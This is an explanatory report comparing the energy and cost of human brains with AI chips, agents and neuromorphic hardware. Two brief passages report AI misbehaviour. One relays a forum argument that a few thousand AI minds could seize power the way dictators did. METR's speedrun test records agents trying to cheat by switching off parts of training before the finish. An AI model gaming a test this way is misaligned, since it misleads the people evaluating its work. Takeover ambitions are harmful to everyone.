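Steven Byrnes won a share of the prize for his entry on chip wiring, but he doubted that the answer mattered. In the comments on the contest, he imagined a server that matched a person's thinking while drawing a thousand times the brain's power. He wrote that its electricity would still cost well below his local minimum wage, so "who cares?" A thousand times the brain's 20 W is 20 kW, which costs $2 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The bill would reach $15 an hour only if the server drew 150 kW, 7,500 times the brain's power.

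Byrnes also expected the world to run out of GPUs long before it ran out of electricity for them, because chips are much harder to make than solar panels. Another forum commenter made a rough cost comparison. A chip that draws 1 kW around the clock needs about 5 kW of panels in Texas, where panels average a fifth of their rated output. At less than 10 cents per watt, the panels cost under $500, while the chip costs about $20,000. Batteries, land and installation would add to the $500, but the total would have to be many times higher to rival the chip's price.

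Cannell largely agreed about the price but made an exception for robots, which have to carry their energy with them. A 20 kW computer would drain a 60 kWh battery, about the size of an electric car's, in three hours. A robot could avoid this by taking instructions over a radio link from a computer elsewhere.

### Electricity's share of a chip-hour

An H100 draws about 0.7 kW, so at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour it uses about 6 cents of electricity an hour. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* puts the price of renting one on a one-year contract at $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 by March 2026. At $2 an hour, electricity would be about 3% of the rent.

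Six cents an hour covers only the chip's electricity. Epoch AI estimates that the rest of the server multiplies the power by 1.53, the network and other computing equipment by another 1.14, and cooling and electrical losses by 1.4 at peak. Together these multiply the power by 2.44, which raises an H100's share of the site's power to 1.7 kW. Eight cents per kilowatt-hour is also a low price. CloudRift's *The True Cost of GPU Ownership* uses 13.41 cents, the average US commercial rate in November 2025. With both corrections, the electricity costs 23 cents an hour.

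GPU rents have gone up too. In mid-October 2026, completed rentals of H100s averaged $2.74 an hour, and the median advertised price was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). Nvidia's newer B200 rented for $9.52 an hour in late November (EconoTimes, *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%*, 2026).

| Chip | Power | Electricity price per kWh | Electricity per hour | Rent per hour | Electricity as share of rent |
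|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 alone | 0.7 kW | 8 cents | 6 cents | $2.00 | 3% |
| H100 with overhead | 1.7 kW | 8 cents | 14 cents | $2.74 | 5% |
| H100 with overhead | 1.7 kW | 13.41 cents | 23 cents | $2.74 | 8% |
| B200 with overhead | 2.3 kW | 13.41 cents | 31 cents | $9.52 | 3% |

Electricity is a larger share of the owner's costs than of the rent, because rent includes the owner's profit, which is large during a shortage. SemiAnalysis puts an eight-chip H100 server at about $250,000 including storage and networking, or $31,000 per chip. Over five years of continuous use, that is 71 cents an hour, about three times the electricity bill. Interest, buildings and staff are extra. The Dutch bank Rabobank estimates that power is 10% to 15% of the total cost of owning a data centre.

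Hardware therefore sets the cost of computing. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the rent on an H100 rose by 65 cents an hour, nearly three times the cost of all the electricity it uses in that hour. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Ostrovsky (2026) concludes that operators who can pay for chips can probably pay for power.

But an AI can be expensive to run even if its electricity is cheap. Byrnes's imagined 20 kW server could power about 12 H100s at 1.7 kW each, and renting all 12 costs about $33 an hour. That might be more than many people earn, even though the electricity costs less than $3 an hour. Whether AI can undercut human wages depends mostly on how many chips each AI needs and for how long.

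### Counting from sunlight

Comparing a brain's watts with a server's treats food and electricity as equivalent, although a joule of food takes far more sunlight to produce. Crops turn only about 0.25% to 0.5% of the sunlight they receive into food energy, while solar panels turn 15% to 20% into electricity. One forum post compared the two using 0.35% for food and 13% for electricity after losses on the way to the chip. Its author guessed that an AI equal to a person could run on ten gaming cards drawing 2 kW in total. On those figures, the AI would need about 15 kW of sunlight and a 100 W human body about 29 kW.

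The result depends on the guess that the AI draws 2 kW. At the same conversion rates, the AI needs less sunlight than a person only if it draws less than 3.7 kW. Byrnes's 20 kW server would need more than five times as much sunlight as a person.

One reader objected that only the brain's share of the body's energy should count, which brings the human figure down to about 6 kW of sunlight, well below the AI's 15 kW. The author answered that only the full chain from sunlight to finished work matters to the economy. He is right to count the whole body when the question is about labour. The same reader correctly noted that the calculation mainly shows how inefficient photosynthesis is and has little bearing on how well the brain computes. The author replied that efficiency per operation is irrelevant if AI already does a task more cheaply.

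Another reader wanted to count the energy used to raise a person on the human side, and to build solar panels and chip factories on the AI side. The author agreed that the better comparison is between one additional person and one additional AI, but he did not calculate it.

A third suggested feeding people algae. The author had seen figures suggesting that algae store 1% to 2% of sunlight, and noted that the body would still have to convert the algae into usable energy. But at 2%, a person who could digest all of the algae would need only 5 kW of sunlight, which would reverse the post's result, though people would have to accept the diet.

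### How many AIs the world's electricity could run

Cannell replied to Byrnes that the amount of electricity could be a limit even when its price is not. He wrote that the world produces less than 5 TW, which would run only 250 million AIs if each used 20 kW. The International Energy Agency's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) puts world consumption in 2025 at 28,600 terawatt-hours (TWh), an average of 3.3 TW. That would run about 160 million AIs if nobody used electricity for anything else. Since an AI can work all 168 hours of the week, they would work as many hours as nearly 700 million full-time employees, or roughly a fifth of the world's workforce.

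| Power per AI | Source of the figure | Electricity per hour at 10 cents per kWh | AIs that 3.3 TW could run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71 W | 10^15 FLOP/s at a Rubin site's peak speed | 0.7 cents | 46 billion |
| 1 kW | Cannell's estimate for copies sharing GPUs | 10 cents | 3.3 billion |
| 2 kW | Ten gaming cards | 20 cents | 1.6 billion |
| 20 kW | Byrnes's thousandfold gap | $2 | 160 million |

Even the AI in the table that uses the most power costs little to run for an hour, but the number of AIs the world could run varies almost 300-fold across the table. Energy efficiency therefore matters much more for the size of an AI workforce than for the cost of running one worker.

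The power available to AI today is a small part of the total. Epoch AI estimates that running every AI chip sold as of 2025 would take about 30 GW, enough for 1.5 million AIs at 20 kW each. Ostrovsky projects that AI data centres in the United States alone could reach 100 GW by 2030 if current trends continue, enough for 5 million such AIs.

Byrnes does not think an AI takeover would need a large number of AIs. Cannell had written that the GPUs Nvidia made in 2021 could together do as many FLOP/s as 5 million brains. Allowing for the GPUs' limited memory cut this to perhaps 5,000 brains, which Byrnes thought would still be plenty, because Hitler and Stalin each took over a noticeable fraction of humanity with one brain. But they also commanded millions of people, and an AI would first have to gain that kind of command.

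### Electricity for a large share of the world's work

In 2026, an engineer who specialises in energy estimated how much electricity AI would need to do a given amount of human work. AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text that is usually a little shorter than a word. The engineer assumed that eight hours of human work takes an AI about 12 million tokens, at an average of $1.40 per million. About 60% of that revenue pays for running the models, and electricity makes up about 12% of the running costs. At 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for one workday is:

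12 × $1.40 × 0.6 × 0.12 ÷ $0.06 ≈ 20 kWh

Spread over eight hours, this is 2.5 kW, about 125 times the brain's power. Doing the work of a billion people would take about 5,000 TWh a year, more than a sixth of the world's electricity consumption in 2025. Matching the whole human workforce would take about 20,000 TWh, or 70% of that consumption. Doing five times that much work would take 100,000 TWh, more than three times the electricity the world now uses.

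These figures could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more. The first version of the estimate assumed 140 million tokens per workday at $5 per million. A reader pointed to records of analysts using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 for tasks such as building financial models, where eight hours' work took roughly 7 to 30 million tokens at about $1 per million. The engineer's revisions cut the central estimate by a factor of about 40. He kept a wide range because work that needs more judgement or context may take many more tokens. He also worked backwards from prices, so a price war or a subsidy would change his answer without changing how much electricity chips use. Direct measurements of energy per task avoid that problem.

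The limit becomes tighter if AI spreads quickly. The engineer considered AI doing half the world's work by 2030, which would need about 11,000 TWh a year at 15 million tokens per workday. He assumed that world generation would grow by 1,000 TWh each year, close to the IEA's forecasts for 2026 and 2027. That adds only 4,000 TWh in four years. He concluded that AI would have to use only about 10 million tokens per workday on average to have a chance. By his own figures, that would still need over 7,000 TWh a year, and staying within 4,000 TWh would mean using about 5.5 million tokens per workday.

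He held the efficiency of chips and models constant, but both are improving quickly. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that energy use per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. It also reports that newer uses, such as video generation and agents that work through long tasks, can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request than simple text. A tenfold reduction would cut the 11,000 TWh to 1,100, but companies may use some of the saved energy for harder tasks.

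### Whether chips or power hold back data centres

Byrnes's prediction that chips would run out first has some support from 2026. In January, C. C. Wei, the chief executive of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, told investors he had heard from cloud companies that "silicon from TSMC is a bottleneck", according to the technology business newsletter Stratechery. The companies told him they had started working on their power supply five or six years earlier.

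In March, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) reached the same conclusion in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*. They estimated that AI would take just under 60% of the output of TSMC's 3-nanometre production lines in 2026 and 86% in 2027, squeezing out most phone and computer chips. TSMC cannot quickly add more lines because it must first build clean rooms to house them. Memory is also scarce, and the IEA expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips use, to last until at least the end of 2027.

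Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* calls the availability of electricity the main bottleneck, but attributes this to the queue for grid connections rather than a lack of energy. The median US power plant waited less than 20 months for a connection in 2005 and 55 months in 2023. According to Rabobank, a grid connection takes three to seven years, while a data centre takes one or two years to build. *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion* (Bryant, 2026) also cites shortages of equipment and labour, and permit delays.

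Many companies are therefore installing their own generators, mostly gas turbines. Rabobank puts the cost of their power at $100 to $165 per megawatt-hour, compared with $90 to $95 from the grid. Even the largest gap adds only about 13 cents to an H100's hourly cost, so paying extra to avoid the queue makes sense. SemiAnalysis counted 75 GW of firm orders for such equipment, including 20 GW from the second quarter of 2026. But orders take years to fill, and *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter's summary of the agency's findings, reports only 5.6 GW under construction.

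Rents for old chips suggest that chips were a tighter limit than power in 2026. SemiAnalysis found customers renewing H100 contracts at the same price they had agreed to two or three years earlier, some through 2028, while deliveries of newer chips ran months behind. If power had been scarce and new chips plentiful, operators would have unplugged their H100s and used the electricity for chips that do more work per watt.

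Power could later become a tighter limit than chips. *The IEA Weighs in* puts the wait for high-end memory at one to two years, compared with two to three for transformers and five for gas turbines. If the chip shortage ends first, data centres with a fixed supply of electricity will be able to do more AI work only by using hardware and software that need less energy per task.

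## What trained AI systems spend on a finished task

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, thinks AI may already use less energy than people to answer questions. At a summit in India in February 2026, he said that training a human takes "20 years of life" and all the food eaten in that time, as well as the evolution of the 100 billion people who have ever lived. He thinks the fair comparison is between an adult and an already trained model answering the same question. On that measure, he said, "probably, AI has already caught up" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI's massive electricity usage*).

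Tom's Hardware objected that OpenAI's technology also grew out of human minds and achievements. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so if evolution counts toward the human energy total, it should count toward the AI's too. But Altman's proposed comparison leaves out evolution and upbringing on both sides and compares only the energy each uses to produce a finished answer.

### Chat replies

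In June 2025, Altman put the average ChatGPT query at 0.34 Wh. Google put the median text prompt to its Gemini app at 0.24 Wh the same year. Microsoft researchers, in *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, estimated a median of 0.31 Wh for large models in efficient data centres, with the middle half of queries between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. Ostrovsky gives about 0.6 Wh for a free chatbot's reply to a 100-word message, including a share of the energy used to develop the model.

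A 20 W brain takes about a minute to use the 0.34 Wh that ChatGPT uses on a reply, and a 100 W body takes 12 seconds. Someone typing a 400-word reply at 40 words a minute needs ten minutes, during which the brain uses 3.3 Wh, ten times as much as ChatGPT. The brain uses less than ChatGPT on short questions, because a person who knows the answer can give it in five seconds, using 0.03 Wh. Altman's claim therefore holds for replies that would take a person more than a minute or so to write, as long as the chatbot's reply is as good.

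The company figures describe ordinary queries, with little detail. Couch (2026), in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, complains that neither Google nor Altman gave the length of a typical query. Google calculated the average energy per prompt for each of its models and reported the figure for the model that handled the median prompt. Harder questions can use far more energy. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), a white paper from the climate-software company Watershed, cites tests in which models that reason at length before answering used about 30 times as much as ordinary ones. Thirty times 0.34 Wh is about 10 Wh, enough to run a brain for half an hour.

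### Agents that work for minutes or hours

An AI agent does a job in many steps. It runs a program or opens a file, reads the result and decides what to do next. Each step is a separate call to the model, and each call includes the whole record of the job so far. According to the Watershed paper, one request can set off from 5 to more than 50 calls.

*Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026) examines ten weeks of one engineer's work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent acted on 746 requests and processed 0.99 billion tokens. Almost 95% of those tokens were text it was re-reading. In a typical call, it re-read about 153,000 tokens to write 389.

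Servers store the results of processing earlier text instead of recomputing them, but they still have to fetch those results from memory for every new token the model writes. In Vartziotis and colleagues' model, this fetching accounts for about 90% of the energy used by the computing equipment. They estimate that the ten weeks took 248 kWh (range 105 to 585 kWh), or about 330 Wh per request. EcoLogits, an existing estimator that ignores the text a model reads, gives only 9.9 kWh, or 13 Wh per request. Neither estimator has been checked against metered energy on records this long, and Vartziotis and colleagues think their own figure is towards the high end of what is plausible.

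Two other heavy users estimated their own energy use. Couch's median Claude Code session took 41 Wh in January 2026. The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather, in Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI*, put his median session that summer at about 600 Wh. Nearly all of the difference comes from the length of the sessions, which was around ten million tokens for Hausfather and 592,000 for Couch. Their estimates of energy per token are close, partly because both assume that re-reading a token takes a tenth as much energy as reading it for the first time. That ratio comes from Anthropic's prices, not from measurement.

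| Estimate | Tokens | Energy | Wh per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Couch, median session | 0.59 million | 41 Wh | 69 |
| Hausfather, eight weeks | 3.2 billion | 170 kWh | 53 |
| Vartziotis and colleagues, ten weeks | 0.99 billion | 248 kWh | 250 |
| EcoLogits, the same ten weeks | 0.99 billion | 9.9 kWh | 10 |

Couch checked his figure against Anthropic's total power use. On a typical day he spent about $17.50 and used about 1,300 Wh, or 75 Wh per dollar. If Anthropic used that much energy for each dollar of its roughly $10 billion in annual revenue, its models would draw about 85 MW. Josh You of Epoch AI had estimated that Anthropic used more than 80 MW for inference, so Couch's figure is about right or somewhat low.

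All of these figures come from models of energy use, but Luo, Li and colleagues measured it directly in *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026). They ran an agent on 50 software-repair tasks from SWE-bench, a standard set of real bugs. The agent used Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model, on a server with two Nvidia chips. The server averaged 1,406 W, and each task took about 2,989 kilojoules (830 Wh), enough to power a human body for more than eight hours. About 44% of the energy went to the server's processors, fans and power supplies, which the chips' power sensors did not measure.

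The agent had the server to itself, which is inefficient. While it waited for a program to finish, the two chips dropped from about 800 W to 150 W, but the rest of the server kept drawing power. A commercial service fills such gaps with other customers' requests. When Luo and colleagues had the same server answer up to about 20 chat requests at once, it used 0.92 joules per token it wrote, compared with 58 for the agent. At 0.92 joules per token, the agent's output of roughly 51,000 tokens per task would have taken 13 Wh instead of 830. A real service would use more than 13 Wh, because an agent's record is much longer than a chat, but the gap suggests how much sharing can save.

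Whether the model uses less energy than a brain can depend on whether its server is shared. Contestants in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination have three hours for 15 problems, or 12 minutes each, in which a brain uses 4 Wh. The model used 87 Wh per problem on the unshared server, but its 10,500 tokens would have taken 2.7 Wh at the shared rate.

### Why energy per token can mislead

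Customers want finished work, and a system that is efficient per token can still waste energy on each finished task. Abkin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents*, tested this for a common energy-saving method, storing a model's numbers with less precision. They gave 29 tasks with automatic pass or fail checks to two open models, each in a 4-bit and an 8-bit version, and measured the energy used.

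They charge the energy of failed attempts to the successful ones:

energy per completed task = energy of a successful attempt + energy of a failed attempt × (1 − p) ÷ p

Here p is the share of attempts that succeed. The energy spent on each finished task includes the energy of, on average, one failed attempt if half of all attempts succeed, and three if a quarter do.

The 4-bit versions used 6–16% less energy per token on average. But on some everyday coding and data tasks, they used more energy per completed task, with a median increase of 66% and a worst case of 3.5 times as much. In one business query, the 4-bit version used 14% less energy per token but needed 59% more tokens, so it used 29% more energy overall, even though both versions succeeded every time. The extra tokens came from badly formed commands, wrong answers and unnecessary repeats of tests. The comparisons of brains and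 chips earlier in this report use the 4-bit speed of Rubin chips and don't account for any such loss.

Using more energy does not reliably produce better work, either. In *Promoting Sustainable Web Agents*, Krupp, Geißler and colleagues (2026) measured the energy use of five agents that navigate websites. The least efficient used ten times as much energy as the most efficient, which also had the highest success rate per step. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) found that, across five kinds of software work, energy use generally rose with the number of agents assigned to a task. *AgentStop* (2026) describes a method for ending agents' runs early on personal computers to waste less energy on attempts that will fail.

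Krupp and colleagues also estimated one agent's energy consumption from its design and published data, then measured it. The estimate was seven times too high, even though the agent's code and models were public. The figures for Claude Code could be wrong by at least as much, since Anthropic hasn't published the size of its models or their energy use.

### One office task

Anand compared the energy people and AI agents use on the kind of work in GDPval, OpenAI's set of realistic professional tasks. A typical task takes a person 404 minutes, or nearly seven hours, during which the brain uses about 135 Wh. At 100 W, the whole body uses about 670 Wh. Anand estimates that an agent uses 50 to 500 Wh and concludes that people and agents use roughly the same amount of energy.

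That range assumes 75,000 to 600,000 tokens, which works out at about 670 to 830 Wh per million. This rate is plausible for text that a model writes or reads for the first time, but several times too high for an agent that mostly re-reads earlier text. The token counts look much too low, because scaling the analysts' records from the previous section to 404 minutes gives 6 to 25 million.

| Basis | Tokens | Wh per million tokens | Energy for the task |
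|---|---|---|---|
| Anand's low estimate | 75,000 | 670 | 50 Wh |
| Anand's high estimate | 600,000 | 830 | 500 Wh |
| Analysts' records, Hausfather's rate | 6 to 25 million | 53 | 0.3 to 1.3 kWh |
| Analysts' records, Vartziotis and colleagues' rate | 6 to 25 million | 250 | 1.5 to 6.3 kWh |

The errors partly cancel, but correcting them raises the range to 0.3–6.3 kWh. On these figures, the agent uses 2 to 46 times as much energy as the brain and 0.5 to 9 times as much as the whole body. The Watershed paper also gives 50 to 500 Wh for an agent's job, but that range is scaled up from the figure for a chat prompt, so it isn't a second measurement.

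The previous section's estimate of 20 kWh for a workday is higher still. It implies about 1,700 Wh per million tokens, seven times Vartziotis and colleagues' rate, perhaps because it is derived from prices.

Office workers need equipment too. Hausfather estimates that his laptop draws about 50 W, or roughly 340 Wh over 404 minutes, which raises the human total to about 1 kWh. Lighting and heating the office would add more.

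Failed attempts and checking, however, raise the energy used per finished task. If the agent succeeds half the time and its failures take as much energy as its successes, the range doubles to 0.6–12.5 kWh per finished task. An hour spent checking the work adds only 100 Wh for the checker's body, and a person who had to redo the whole task would add about 670 Wh. People also make mistakes and have their work checked, so a complete comparison would need a human failure rate.

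### Adding training to both sides

Training a frontier model takes far more energy than the roughly 17,500 kWh of food a person eats by age 20. According to Ostrovsky, training the final version of xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took as much energy as a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year. An average American accounts for about 12,000 kWh of electricity a year and about 80,000 kWh of energy in all forms, so the training took about 50 million kWh if the comparison covers only electricity, or 320 million if it covers all energy. That equals the food energy 2,700 to 18,000 people eat from birth to age 20.

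Ostrovsky reports that the final training run accounts for less than a quarter of research computing at OpenAI and at two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. The rest goes to experiments, failed attempts and unreleased models.

Even the full total is small when divided among a model's users, though. If developing a model took four times 320 million kWh and 100 million people used it, each user's share would be about 13 kWh. The share per task is harder to work out, because AI companies don't disclose how much work a model does before they replace it. In the Watershed paper's example of a company using a frontier model, training makes up between 32% and 56% of emissions, depending on the model's assumed lifetime output. If energy follows the same proportions, training adds about 50% to 130% to the energy used to run each task.

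Based on the first section's figures, a person's upbringing adds at most 1.4 kWh to the office task, and the food eaten outside working hours adds another 2.1 kWh. Every row of the table except the first assumes the agent needs two attempts per success.

| What counts | Person | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| The brain alone, or one attempt by the agent | 0.13 kWh | 0.3 to 6.3 kWh |
| The whole body at work, or two attempts | 0.7 kWh | 0.6 to 12.5 kWh |
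| Upbringing or training as well | 2.1 kWh | 0.9 to 28 kWh |
| Food outside working hours as well | 4.2 kWh | 0.9 to 28 kWh |

The brain alone uses less energy than the agent, even at the bottom of the agent's range. Including the rest of the body makes the ranges overlap, and the result then depends on how many tokens the job takes and how much energy each one uses, both of which are uncertain by a factor of four or five. Altman's claim is well supported for chat replies but not for a day's office work.

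### What an agent's hour costs

Electricity is only a few per cent of the cost of renting a chip, so an agent can use more energy than a person and still be cheaper, or use less and be more expensive. In December 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord asked in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* whether agents were becoming more expensive relative to people as they took on longer jobs.

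He used data from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a person. METR had published a chart of how each model's time horizon grew as spending per task increased. For people, the line is nearly straight, since eight hours of an engineer's work costs eight times as much as one. For models, it flattens out, and extra spending eventually barely lengthens the time horizon.

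Ord divided each model's spending by its time horizon to get an hourly cost, and compared it with $120 an hour for a software engineer. At their most economical, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 cost about 40 cents an hour, and OpenAI's o3 cost $40. Models cost far more near their limits, where Grok 4 rose to $13 an hour. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks. At its full horizon of an hour and a half, o3 failed half its tasks and cost $350 an hour, nearly three times the engineer's rate.

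Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, which Ord took as moderate evidence that the cost of the best performance was rising exponentially. If so, forecasts based on time horizons would predict when agents can do a job, but not when using them is worth the cost. He warned that METR had estimated OpenAI's prices from those of an older, more expensive model, so the true costs might be several times lower.

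A forum post in 2026 reanalysed METR's data and found no such rise. For tasks that each model had completed at around its time horizon, it compared the price of the tokens with the cost of a person doing the same work. The best models cost about 3% as much as people, and this share had not grown as models improved. Capping the AI's spending at one thirty-second of the human cost barely slowed progress, and the time horizon still doubled about every three months.

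The author attributes the disagreement to how Ord calculated the hourly cost. METR's chart shows a spending limit that applies to every task, and any run that exceeds it counts as a failure. To reach a time horizon of an hour and a half, a model has to succeed on some tasks that take a person four hours or more, so the limit has to be high enough to pay for those. Ord divided that limit by the shorter horizon. GPT-5 completed tasks of one to two hours for a median of $1.29, but Ord's method uses the limit needed to reach a horizon in that range, which is more than $10. The author estimates that this method overstates hourly costs by a factor of 9 to 64, depending on the model.

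This is a strong objection to Ord's dollar figures, since a company pays for the tokens a task uses, not for the limit. But the 3% figure may be too low, because it covers only successful runs, and models may succeed mostly on the cheaper tasks of a given length. The author found that including failures raised the share for some of OpenAI's early reasoning models but changed little for most others.

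Human checking probably matters more. METR, reviewing ways to measure cost in July 2026, notes that the GDPval researchers add the cost of expert review and rework to the cost of running the model. At $120 an hour, a person would cost about $810 for the 404-minute office task, and an agent at 3% of that would cost $24. One hour of expert checking would cost $120, five times as much as the agent. If the expert also had to redo half the tasks from scratch, the average cost would be about $550, which is about a third less than having a person do the task, and almost all of it would be for human labour.

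Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to a related essay by Ord, estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls roughly five- to tenfold each year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 matched that score with about 5 million. The newer model cost more per token, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, equivalent to fivefold a year. At tenfold a year, a job that costs $50,000 when an AI first manages it would cost $500 two years later. Epoch AI warns that the trend may make small models look better than they are, because they learn by imitating larger ones and tend to do better on benchmarks than in general use.

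### METR's expenditure horizon

Ord and his critic both worked with tasks that have a right answer and an end. Much valuable work is open-ended, and spending more keeps improving the result. In July 2026, METR proposed a measure for such work called the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which a person and an agent achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the person on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

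METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible. METR had earlier counted 77 records set by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. Interviews with two of the most active contributors suggested that each further 1% improvement took about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. An AI model that judged the effort behind past records gave a similar figure, but METR calls both estimates very uncertain.

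METR then ran agents on the March 2026 record, each with continuous access to four servers of H100 chips and a budget of around $10,000. On most runs, 70–90% of the spending went to experiments rather than the agents' own tokens. Because training times vary by chance, METR re-tested the final programs, and the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, GPT-5.5 made the program about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, and the expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300.

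Even with a horizon of $3,300, spending another $3,300 on the same agent may not produce the same gain again. According to METR, an agent can find only certain kinds of improvement, and once it has found those, further spending helps little. People progress more slowly at first but keep going. The agents saved a small part of the estimated $250,000 cost of all the human work on the speedrun. The contest's maintainer judged about 70% of their ideas good enough to adopt in principle, but described most as adjustments to settings. The agents also tried to cheat, for example by switching off parts of the training just before the finish.

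The test could make agents look better or worse than they are. METR says its set-up probably wasted money on experiments, though it doubts that a cheaper set-up would find many more improvements. A model would do misleadingly well if its developer had trained it on the speedrun, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has disclosed whether it did this. METR also tested agents working alone, while most researchers use them as assistants.

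METR's test used models that are no longer the best available. It did not include Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5, which came out later, according to The Decoder. Anthropic says that Opus 5 needs 26% fewer steps than Opus 4.8 for similar results. On ARC-AGI-3, a test that puts models into unfamiliar games without instructions, Opus 5 scored 30.2%, compared with 1.5% for Opus 4.8. If a newer agent outperformed people at every budget, the two curves would never cross and the expenditure horizon would be undefined. METR would then measure agents as it measures people, by the dollar cost of each further 1%.

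## How efficient neuromorphic chips are in practice

The agents in the previous section ran on ordinary AI chips, which do a lot of arithmetic for every token and draw power even when idle. Neuromorphic engineers hope to use less energy by building chips that work more like the brain. On small tasks, these chips have used ten to a hundred times less energy. On language models the savings are smaller, and in some tests there are none.

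### What engineers copy from the brain

In *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI*, Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues (2026) attribute the brain's low energy use to its architecture, how its cells signal and how it learns. Chip designers have borrowed mostly from the brain's architecture and signalling.

Most neurons are silent at any moment. Zhou, Gao and colleagues, in *Exploiting neuro-inspired dynamic sparsity for energy-efficient intelligent perception*, estimate how often they fire from the brain's power. A spike arriving at a synapse drives a current of about 10^-10 amps at a tenth of a volt for a millisecond, which takes 10^-14 joules. A 10 W brain can then afford about one spike per neuron per second:

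10^11 neurons × 10^4 synapses each × 10^-14 joules × 1 spike per second = 10 W

A neuron that spikes once a second, for about a millisecond, is silent 99.9% of the time. One spike a second is a rough estimate, since a brain with 10^14 synapses instead of 10^15 would have enough energy for ten, but Carlsmith's range of 0.1 to 1 is no higher. A chip can also save energy by doing arithmetic only for active neurons.

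Neurons also keep a running record of their recent inputs, so they can respond mainly to changes. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a driver, who can predict the passing scenery but not a child running into the road. In neuromorphic cameras, each pixel likewise sends a signal only when its brightness changes. Most AI models instead run their whole network on every input. *Bridging Brains and Machines* (2025) cites studies in which networks trained to use little energy learned, without further instruction, to predict their inputs and signal mainly what they had not predicted.

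The brain's physical parts save energy too. Synapses store connection strengths where the computing happens, so little data has to travel. Neurons work at about 70 millivolts, roughly a tenth of a chip's voltage, and add up their inputs as electric charge, whereas a digital chip switches many transistors to add numbers. The best-known neuromorphic chips copy only the first of these features, by placing memory beside computation. Intel's Loihi 2, IBM's NorthPole and SpiNNaker2 (from universities in Dresden and Manchester) are all digital and run at ordinary chip voltages.

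Toyoizumi and colleagues note that the brain's energy use hardly changes with what it is doing, another feature that engineers often overlook. They suggest that the brain's background activity at rest may reduce the energy it needs to respond when something happens. Much of the background energy use is physical upkeep. According to Quanta Magazine, neurons use at least half of the brain's energy to hold the voltages that keep them ready to fire. Neuromorphic chips, by contrast, are designed to draw almost no power when idle. That suits a sensor that seldom detects anything, but it matters less in a data centre that is constantly processing requests.

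### Loihi 2 and Hala Point

In 2024, Intel put 1,152 Loihi 2 chips in a case the size of a microwave oven and delivered it to Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre. Intel (2024) reports that the machine, called Hala Point, has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses and draws at most 2,600 W. It can run all its neurons 20 times faster than a brain does.

The brain's 10^14 synapses run on 20 W, or 0.2 picowatts each. Hala Point draws 2,600 W, or about 20 nanowatts per synapse. That is 100,000 times as much as the brain uses, or 5,000 times after allowing for Hala Point's speed. Darwin Monkey, a larger spiking machine that China's Zhejiang University unveiled in August 2025, uses about the same power per synapse as Hala Point. It has more than 2 billion neurons and 100 billion synapses on 960 chips, and draws about 2,000 W.

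Intel also reports that Hala Point can perform 15 trillion 8-bit operations per joule, about twice the figure for a Rubin data centre. According to a footnote, the network in this test received random noise, so it did no useful task. Intel had removed nine-tenths of its connections, and only a tenth of its neurons were active at a time, so the chips could skip about 99 of every 100 multiplications. The figure seems to include the skipped multiplications, because Intel gives the machine's capacity as 380 trillion synaptic operations per second, which is only about 150 billion per joule at full power. Counting them is reasonable if the thinned network performs as well as the full one, but a test on random noise can't show that.

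Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, came closer to measuring useful cognition. They ran a language model with 370 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) on 24 Loihi 2 chips. The model's designers had replaced its large multiplications with additions and other simple steps, which suit the chip. The model wrote 41.5 tokens per second and used 405 millijoules per token, so the chips together drew about 17 W, close to the power of a human brain. On a Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer for robots and other devices, an ordinary model with 400 million parameters used at least 719 millijoules per token, and one with 500 million at least 785.

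Loihi 2 therefore used about half the energy per token, but its model averaged about 40% on six multiple-choice tests, compared with 51% for the 500-million-parameter model on the Jetson. Guessing would score about 33%, so the Jetson's model beat guessing by nearly three times as much. The Jetson's models also used 16-bit numbers, and shorter ones would probably have saved energy. Abreu and colleagues had not yet put the first and last layers of Loihi 2's model on the chips, and the last layer alone would need seven more chips.

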